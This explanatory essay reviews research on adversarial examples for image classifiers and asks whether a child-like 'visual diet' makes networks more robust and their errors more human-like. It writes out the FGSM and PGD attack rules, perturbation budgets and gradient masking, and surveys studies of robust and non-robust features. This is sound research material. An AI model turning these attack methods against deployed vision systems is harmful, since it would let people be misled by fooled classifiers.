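# Human-like visual training data, adversarial robustness and human-like errors in neural networks

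## Adversarial images, visual diet and the three claims at issue

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and gave the result to GoogLeNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The network's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", although the two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern changed each of the numbers that make up the picture by 0.007, up or down. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that this change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file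 to store.

One proposed reason for the difference is how people and networks learn to see. An image classifier usually learns from sharp photographs in shuffled order, whereas a child learns from a continuous, first-person view that starts out blurred and pale. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, are among the researchers who suspect that this difference in visual experience explains much of the difference in behaviour, and that removing it would make networks harder to fool and more like people in what they see. "Visual diet" means everything about the images a learner trains on, including their content, viewpoint, quality, order and continuity in time.

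### The perturbation budget

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). In an 8-bit file each number runs from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255, so that the same number runs from 0 to 1. An attack on the picture $x$ adds a perturbation $\delta$, another list of the same length, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) caps the size of $\delta$. There are two common ways to measure that size:

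$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single number in the picture, so a limit of 4/255 (about 0.0157 on the 0 to 1 scale) lets the attacker shift every number by up to four of the 255 steps. The L2 measure is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, so the attacker can make a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows moving one number by half its range or all 3,072 numbers by about 2.3 steps each.

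Converting either kind of budget between the two pixel scales means multiplying or dividing by 255. Converting between L-infinity and L2 depends on how many numbers make up the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 numbers, and shifting each by 4/255 produces an L2 distance of about 6.1. For comparison, the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130.

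Budgets in the literature differ widely. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust classifiers with fixed budgets, which many later papers use. Its L-infinity budgets are much larger than those of Lu and colleagues, and much smaller than the one Elsayed and colleagues used for pictures they showed to people.

| Budget on the 0 to 1 scale | Steps out of 255 | Where it appears |
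|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.03 to 0.26 | Gradient-sign attacks in Lu and colleagues |
| 4/255 ≈ 0.0157 | 4 | ImageNet ranking of Croce and colleagues |
| 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 | 8 | Ranking of Croce and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs |
| 32/255 ≈ 0.1255 | 32 | Main experiment of Elsayed and colleagues |

The strongest budget in the top row is about a sixteenth of the ImageNet standard. A network could do well at 0.001 and fail at 0.0157, so a robustness figure means little without its budget. The scale also matters. The panda's 0.007 refers to pixel values after GoogLeNet's own conversion to real numbers, so multiplying it by 255 would wrongly give 1.8 steps for a change smaller than one.

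Researchers disagree about how large the perturbation budget should be. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that an attack at 8/255 alters pictures so much that even simple software can detect it. This is a fair objection when the concern is security, but it matters less in a comparison with human vision, where the question is whether a person would still give the picture its original label. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example must, by definition, cause a mistake, but the change need not be invisible. Their perturbations, at 32 steps, were plainly visible, yet small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still name the original object.

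### How an attack finds the change

A neural network is trained to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answer gets further from the correct one. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and change the pixels to increase the loss. An attack that uses the model's own gradients in this way is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the answers, or reuse adversarial examples made against another network.

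The panda came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative, so each number in the picture moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. To steer the network toward a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step.

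FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed, and that many small steps work better than one large one. Small steps work better because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image, and after a large step it may no longer point in a direction that increases the loss.

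Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each small step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a picture that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Suppose one number in the original picture is 100, the budget is four steps out of 255 and $\alpha$ is one step. The permitted range is 96 to 104. If the gradient points upward five times running, the fifth step reaches 105 and the projection brings it back to 104. Meanwhile the other numbers go on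 moving, and the gradient at 104 may later point down again.

The attacker can also repeat the procedure from random starting points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several pictures. The attacks ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and they did not rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss.

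### Why random noise is an easier test

Images can also be degraded in ways that don't target a particular network, such as camera noise, blur, snow or heavy compression. Corruption robustness is a network's accuracy on such images. Croce and colleagues measure it as average accuracy over many types and severities of corruption. Robust accuracy, the corresponding measure for adversarial attacks, is based on the worst case, so an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget.

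Goodfellow and colleagues give a simple account of why an adversarial perturbation can affect a model far more than a random one of the same size. Suppose a model multiplies each number in the picture by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the total by $w \cdot \delta$. If the attacker changes each number by $\varepsilon$ and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, every term has the same sign and the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel and the expected shift is zero. For weights of equal size, a typical random shift is about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. With 150,528 inputs, the adversarial perturbation therefore shifts the total about 388 times as much as a typical random one.

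Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the reasoning to apply. In a control experiment that supports their argument, training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM examples. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of these examples. Similar networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise used in training.

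Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures, which an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

Researchers do not always use separate terms for these tests. Lu and colleagues list additive Gaussian and uniform noise among their black-box adversarial attacks. Such noise is not optimised to fool the network, so improved resistance to it is better read as corruption robustness. To separate the two effects, Elsayed and colleagues included a control in which they turned each adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to the image. This left the pattern's overall statistics nearly the same but destroyed its fit with the image. Both versions degrade the image about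 equally, so any extra effect of the upright pattern must come from its adversarial design.

### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

Computing exact robust accuracy is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. This count can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. Suppose adversarial examples exist for 95 of 100 pictures and the attack finds only 60 of them. The reported robust accuracy would be 40%, when the true figure is 5%.

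Too few iterations or a badly chosen step size can cause such misses. So can gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer helps find them. For example, if a network first rounds its input to a few coarse levels, tiny changes to a pixel usually don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation to get a usable gradient.

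*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies such attacks to thirteen more defences. Croce and colleagues say that new adaptive attacks broke many recent defences even though their inventors had tried adaptive tests. Their ranking uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes two automatic versions of PGD and one method that needs no gradients. They also invite adaptive attacks.

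Any change in training, including a new visual diet, can change a network's gradients. Standard attacks may then work less well for reasons unrelated to the network's real vulnerability. This can happen even though a visual diet is not a defence in the usual sense and nobody designs one to hide gradients. Carlini and colleagues hold studies that compare machines with people to the same standard as security work, because both require measuring how vulnerable the system is at worst.

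### The parts of a visual diet

ImageNet training differs from a child's visual experience in several ways at once, and an experiment can change them separately.

One difference is that human vision improves after birth, while conventional training uses full-quality photographs throughout. Lu and colleagues model the development of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity. By the estimate they use for sharpness, a person with 20/20 vision can make out about 450 light-dark cycles across an object that spans 15 degrees of the visual field, while a person with 20/600 vision can make out about 15. In their model, colour sensitivity starts at zero in the newborn and rises to the adult level. Conventional training may mix in some blurred or grey copies at random, as Lu and colleagues did for their comparison networks, but image quality does not progress from poor to good.

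A child's visual experience is also continuous in time. As a child walks round a chair, they see the same chair from gradually changing angles. ImageNet contains single photographs of many different chairs, and training shuffles them among pictures of everything else, so one picture doesn't help predict the next. A schedule that runs from blurred to sharp does not supply this continuity, because it orders only the quality of the pictures, not their content.

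A small child's first-person view also differs from a photograph, for which someone has chosen a subject, stepped back and framed it. The child sees things from low down, often at odd angles, with a hand in the way or half the object out of view.

Object categories and scene context differ as well. ImageNet's standard version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", which Elsayed and colleagues doubted their volunteers could name. Ecoset, another training collection, has 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories such as "dog" and "chair". Backgrounds also carry information about the category. When Elsayed and colleagues prepared a cat-or-dog task, they had to discard ImageNet pictures with large green lawns because almost all of them showed dogs. A network trained on such pictures can rely partly on grass to identify dogs.

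The last difference is how the eye samples a scene. A classifier usually receives the whole image at once, as a rectangular grid with uniform resolution. The human eye has high resolution only in roughly the central five degrees of its view, and the brain builds up a scene through a series of rapid eye movements. Elsayed and colleagues note that the eye does not pass on fine detail from the edge of its view, so an adversarial perturbation that depends on that detail cannot affect what a person sees.

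Replacing ImageNet with video from a child's head camera changes the continuity, viewpoint and objects at once, so an improvement could come from any of them. Lu and colleagues use a training schedule that changes only the quality of the images over time. They keep ordinary photographs with their usual framing and categories, and leave first-person video and active looking to future work.

### Shape bias

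People and networks can give the same answer for different reasons. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which cues each uses by making pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. For that picture, ResNet-50, a standard network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its top three answers included no kind of cat. People mostly go by the shape and see a cat.

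Pictures of this kind are cue-conflict images, and shape bias summarises the answers to a set of them:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

$N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. On 1,280 such images, people scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

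The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. A network that named the shape in 90 pictures, the texture in 10 and something unrelated in 900 would score 90%, close to a human score, despite getting nearly every picture wrong. Lu and colleagues also usually report the median over the 16 object categories, so small differences between their figures and other people's may not be meaningful.

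### Three claims that can come apart

Researchers who study visual diets make three claims, often together. The first is that the network is less vulnerable to adversarial images, meaning that it has higher robust accuracy under a stated attack and budget. The second is that its errors are more human-like, meaning that it misclassifies the images that people misclassify. They test this with error consistency, which measures how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The third is that the network uses different features, meaning that it bases its answers on other patterns in the image, such as outlines instead of surfaces, or relies less on non-robust features, which predict the label in the data but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

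A network can become less vulnerable to adversarial images without coming to rely on shape as people do. Lu and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, for their comparison networks. These networks resisted FGSM and a closely related attack well, but they did not reach the near-human shape bias of the networks trained on the developmental diet.

Changing the features a network uses does not necessarily make its errors human-like. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. It also handled almost every distortion they tried better than the ordinary network did, but it was worse with blur, which people tolerate well. They suspect this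 is because the paintings contain too much fine detail. None of the distortions was an attack optimised against the network, so the gains are not direct evidence about adversarial vulnerability.

Human-like errors guarantee neither of the other two. Suppose a person and a network look at the same 100 photographs and miss the same 20, because the object in them is tiny and half in shadow. Small size and poor lighting hide both texture and outline, so the network may still have recognised the other 80 by texture. A PGD attack at 4/255 might also overturn all 80 of its correct answers without the person noticing any change. Robustness doesn't guarantee human-like errors either. A second network might get 80 photographs right and keep all those answers under the attack, yet miss 20 that any child would find easy.

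## Why training data might or might not be the cause

The case for a more human-like visual diet is an argument in four steps:

1. A network that learns to classify images uses whatever patterns predict the label, whether or not people use them.
2. Photographs from the internet contain predictive patterns that people do not use.
3. Human visual experience makes those patterns unreliable, because they change or vanish with movement, distance, light and blur.
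4. A network that learned from the same kind of experience would therefore drop them, and an attacker could no longer exploit them.

The first two steps come mainly from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They point out that training for accuracy does not favor "a tail" or "ears" over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. In a 2020 tutorial on this work, *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, Santurkar says networks are brittle largely because they solve the task differently from people.

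*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a general version of the third step. High accuracy under fixed conditions often depends on shortcuts that hold in one environment and fail in another. A model is robust if its answers stay the same across a family of environments. Green lawns help identify dogs in ImageNet, but they are of little use to a child who sees dogs on pavements, sofas and beaches.

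A similar argument appears on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, in discussions of the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary of something that keeps only the information relevant to distant parts of the world. For example, an engineer usually needs to know only the angle of a gear. John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of cognitive systems converge on approximately the same ones. Texture bias looks like a counterexample, since shape seems the more natural summary to people. One reply is that human vision developed on moving images, while classifiers are trained on still ones, and that an ancestor who studied a leaping tiger's fur but missed its approaching shape would not have survived. If this is right, networks that learn from video should rely more on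 shape.

*Abstractions are not Natural* gives a thought experiment about the effect of data. Two systems have the same goals and the same freedom to explore, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms a concept of blue, this is weak evidence about whether blue is a natural concept, because the second system never had the observations it would need to form it.

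Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about this because a system has to represent what people value before it can aim at it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that even if a learned function that rates actions is right on nearly all ordinary inputs, a powerful search for the actions it rates highest may find strange ones that it rates wrongly. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, expected gradient descent to leave such errors in learned functions, and thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that handling every perturbation takes a larger network and more data than handling most of them, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. If the diet argument is right, robustness also depends on the kind of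 data.

### Two experiments that changed only the images

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. In a two-way task with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label, and $\gamma$-robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation in the permitted set $\Delta$:

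$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the left-hand condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the right-hand one for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

Their first experiment tried to strip such features out of CIFAR-10. They first adversarially trained a ResNet-50, assuming it would rely mostly on robust features. For each training image, they then picked another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the new image the original's label. Because the starting image was chosen without regard to that label, whatever remained of it could not help predict the label. They then trained a fresh network on the new images, without adversarial examples,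 and tested it on the unmodified test set.

| Training | Unaltered test images | Attack at L2 0.25 | Attack at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control images came from the same procedure, but with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. Training on them gave no protection, so the benefit did not come from scrambling the pictures. In a check for weak attacks, which used PGD with up to 2,500 steps and a second loss function, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. Networks of other designs showed the same pattern.

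This is the best evidence that training images alone can make a network more robust, since the training method stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence that human-like images would do so. The robust images were made using an adversarially trained network, which had already separated robust features from the rest, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a child's view of the world separates them in the same way. Even with these images, the new network had less than a third of the adversarially trained network's accuracy at the larger budget.

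The second experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each training image and used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to alter the image until an ordinary network classified it as the target. They then labelled the image with the target, so a picture that a person would still plainly see as a dog might be labelled "cat". In one version they picked the target at random, and in the other it was always the next class on the list after the image's original class. They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on real photographs with correct labels.

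On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, accuracy was 63.3% with the random version and 43.7% with the fixed version. On a simplified ImageNet with nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed version gives stronger evidence. If dogs are always labeled "cat", a network that learns from their visible shape will misclassify real dogs as cats. It can do well on real photographs only by learning from the faint perturbation, which contains patterns that an ordinary network associates with cats. Those patterns also identify cats in unaltered photographs, so they are real regularities in the data.

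The same idea would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned similar non-robust features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50.

### Objections from the *Distill* discussion

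*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published several replies to this work in August 2019, some of which changed how much the experiments can bear.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations also carried some robust features. An attack toward "cat" can slightly strengthen a robust cat feature. When labels are random, nothing else about that feature predicts the label, so a network could learn from the small increase. Goh trained a linear model on the random-label set using only features he could prove were robust, and it scored 23.5% on the real test set. The same method scored 6.81% on the fixed-label set, which is below chance, as expected when robust features point to the wrong class. The 63.3% from the random-label set therefore overstates what a network can learn from non-robust features alone, but the 43.7% from the fixed-label set does not.

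*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from false labels on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test images right, and had it label the training set. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that false labels from a trained network pass on information about that network, and that the adversarial version is a special case.

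Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept most of this description in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog, the next network still learns from that error that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. But they argue that a network can pass on a useful skill this way only if the features it passes on are useful, as they originally claimed.

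The most important objection to the diet argument is in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. At each step of the attack, he pushed one network toward a wrong answer while holding ten similar networks to the correct one. The results fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the experiment of training a network on mislabelled adversarial examples, accuracy on real test images was 23.7% with ordinary PGD examples but only 2.5% with his own, because the network had learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels.

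Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Every image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule would withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of only 0.01 per pixel then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so in this case the brittleness came from memorising wrong labels.

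Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can also come from such bugs. They say they never meant to claim otherwise, or that the dataset is the only cause. They claim that fixing the bugs will not be enough as long as useful non-robust features remain. Removing those features through a new diet would not be enough either, because the bugs would remain. Because Nakkiran's examples hardly transfer between networks, a new diet might protect better against attacks transferred from another network than against white-box attacks. A study that tested only transferred attacks would then overstate the benefit.

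The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is also unsettled. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows two ways to build one. The first adds up many weak, fragile signals that together predict the label. The second blends a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and the blend also counts as useful and non-robust. Such a blend could not explain the fixed-label result, because the attack would flip only its useless part. The formal definition covers both kinds, so anyone who claims that a training dataset removes non-robust features needs a test that can distinguish them.

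### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a toy problem in which many weak signals add up to one strong one. A version with specific numbers shows how changing the training data could make a classifier more robust, and how it could fail to do so.

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.04 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 52% of the time, but their average predicts the label very well because averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01 while the signal stays at 0.04.

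The best classifier weights each feature by the evidence it gives, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of how much more likely one label is than the other). For the strong feature this is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. For each weak feature it is 0.08 times the feature's value. The score is then

$$s = 2.94\,x_1 + 0.08\sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001} x_i$$

and the classifier answers +1 when $s$ is positive. When the label is +1, the weak features contribute 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. They easily outvote the strong feature when it is wrong, and the classifier is right more than 99.99% of the time.

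If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.08 against the label, each weak feature averages −0.04, and together the weak features contribute −32. The strong feature can add only about 2.7, so accuracy falls to about 0.01%. By Ilyas and colleagues' measure of usefulness, the attack lowers each weak feature from 0.04 to −0.04, but the strong feature only from 0.90 to 0.82.

Suppose next that all the weak features in each training example shift together by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.04, much as a change of light or focus might alter many fine details of a picture at once. Test examples have no such shift. In training, averaging the weak features no longer removes the noise, and as a group they would be right only about 83% of the time. The best weight for each falls by a factor of 17, from 0.08 to about 0.0047.

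| Shift against the label, per feature | Classifier from clean data | Classifier from data with shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.99% | 95.1% |
| 0.08 | 0.01% | 91.2% |
| 0.12 | about 0% | 0.6% |

The classifier trained on noisy data mostly follows the strong feature, which contributes 2.94, while the weak features typically contribute 1.88. Under a shift of 0.08, the strong feature still outweighs the weak ones in most cases. Beyond about 0.097, the weak features usually outweigh the strong one again, but they now favor the wrong class, so accuracy collapses. The noise made the classifier rely less on the weak features, but it still uses them.

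The size of shift at which accuracy collapses depends on how the classifier is fitted. A least-squares fit to the same noisy data gives the strong feature relatively more weight. It still scores about 95% at a shift of 0.12 and fails only at about 0.20. Adversarial training does much better. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this kind of problem, it yields a classifier with 95% accuracy under any shift smaller than 1.

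The effect also depends on the weak features sharing the same noise. If each weak feature received its own independent noise of 0.04, the noise would average out and the best weights would hardly change. This may partly explain why Goodfellow and colleagues got almost no protection from training on random pixel noise. To protect a network, training data needs variation that disrupts many fragile patterns together.

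The order of training matters too. If the final stage uses clean data, the weak features become reliable again, and more training would push their weights back up. The usual training loss in this linear problem has a single minimum, so with enough clean training the classifier ends up where it would have been without the noise. Deep networks have many possible end points, so early training data might have a lasting effect on them. But the final stage could still undo that effect in any schedule that ends with sharp, full-colour photographs, as the developmental visual diet does.

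The more robust classifier is wrong on about 5% of clean examples, while the other is almost never wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable for a robust classifier here. If a strong feature is right 95% of the time and the attacker can shift each feature by twice its average signal, any classifier that errs on a fraction $\delta$ of clean examples has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, however much data it learns from.

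Real networks show a related pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and reports that smaller perturbations tended to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, going from 70% to 80% accuracy roughly halves the perturbation needed, measured by L-infinity distance. The networks also differed in design and size, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the features they used. Tsipras and colleagues came closer to isolating it with handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier trained on only the pixels that correlated well with the label was robust without adversarial training, and adding the weaker pixels back raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

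### High-dimensional geometry and too few samples

Some rival theories explain adversarial examples without fragile patterns in the photographs. One holds that images have so many dimensions that, for certain kinds of data, any boundary between classes must pass close to a large share of the images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues on two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on a million points to tell which sphere each belonged to made no errors on ten million new points. But its boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so it assigned some points on one sphere to the other. The data contained no misleading pattern, and the correct rule was simply to measure the distance from the centre.

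If geometry alone made networks vulnerable, changing the training data could not help. Ilyas and colleagues respond that adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on standard datasets, so geometry cannot impose such a strict limit there. The results on spheres fit better with a weaker claim, that near-perfect accuracy on ordinary data leaves many details of the decision boundary undetermined, and an attacker looks for the details the network got wrong.

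Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, turn this into a claim about the number of training examples. In their main model, each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and the two clouds overlap enough to make individual measurements unreliable. One labelled example can be enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier points only roughly in the right direction, and its many small errors mostly cancel on ordinary test points, but an attacker can make them add up. Reducing the error under attack to 1% takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and they prove that no learning method can succeed with far fewer. For a fixed attack budget $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. That root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10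 picture and 388 for a typical ImageNet input, but these figures are not estimates for real data, because photographs are not round clouds.

Their experiments showed a similar gap. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of test images, even though it classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly.

On this account, a child's experience might help because there is so much of it. Most of it comes without labels, but Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that this need not matter. They split the expected error under attack into ordinary classification error and the instability of the network's answers under perturbation. Instability can be measured without labels, by checking whether the answer changes. In theory, with enough unlabelled images,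 learning to be robust becomes almost as easy as ordinary learning. In their experiments, adding unlabelled images to adversarial training improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, their method still attacks the images during training, so it does not show that a network would become robust just from seeing more of the world.

More data does not reliably fix the problem either. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Chen et al., 2020) proves that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and standard models on ordinary test data. In the worked example above, the best classifier would be just as fragile with unlimited data, because the weak features do predict the label.

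Ilyas and colleagues consider their view compatible with that of Schmidt and colleagues. A network that gives up non-robust features gets less information from each image, so it should need more images. But a shortage of data alone would not explain the mislabelled-image experiment, because in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, perturbations of that size could not teach a new classifier to recognise the target class. In tests of human-like training data, the comparison network should see as many images, and as varied a set of them. Otherwise researchers could mistake a gain from quantity for a gain from human-like content.

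### Simple features and network design

Training finds some patterns more easily than others, and which ones it finds depends on the network's design. So the claim that a network uses whatever predicts the label is also too strong. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features behind adversarial examples.

In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1, much as most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Rounding each input to the nearer of the two values first removes the need for extra examples, because small perturbations don't survive the rounding. On real handwritten digits, adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the amount of data that adversarial training needed, so a small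 change to the network's design helped without any change to the images. The rounding works because digits are nearly binary, which isn't true of colour photographs.

A similar point about texture comes up in the natural abstraction discussion. Most of the networks in the early studies are convolutional. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, which may favour repeating patterns over outlines whatever the training data. However, Ilyas and colleagues got much more robust networks from the same designs and training method by using the modified images in their robust dataset. This limits how much design alone can explain, and design and data probably interact.

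A network's tendency to learn simple rules can make it more or less robust. Nakkiran's black and white squares have a simple, robust solution, which the network learned early in training and later lost. In other problems, the robust rule may be the complicated one. Ilyas and colleagues describe theoretical examples in which a robust classifier exists but is too hard to compute or too complex, while every image also contains a faint signal that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can score perfectly by using that signal. Training data that scrambled the signal would prevent this, but the network would still need enough capacity to learn the robust rule, which agrees with Christiano's guess. A small network might therefore gain little from training data that helps a large one.

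*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a cause inside the network. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. A perturbation might then disturb many features slightly and have a large combined effect, even if each feature is sensible on its own. Different training data would reduce this effect only if it changed how many features overlap or how they do so.

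### Whether people learn their robustness

The least tested step of the argument is the claim that human experience makes fragile patterns unreliable. Unreliable patterns are different from non-robust ones, which an attacker can alter with a small change to the image. The lawn behind a dog is unreliable because it is missing when the dog is indoors. The fine grain of the dog's fur is always there, so it may predict "dog" in every setting, yet an attacker might still be able to alter it by changing pixel values by four steps out of 255. Varied experience would teach a network to ignore the lawn, but it would teach the network to ignore the fur's grain only if blur, distance or dim light hid it often enough.

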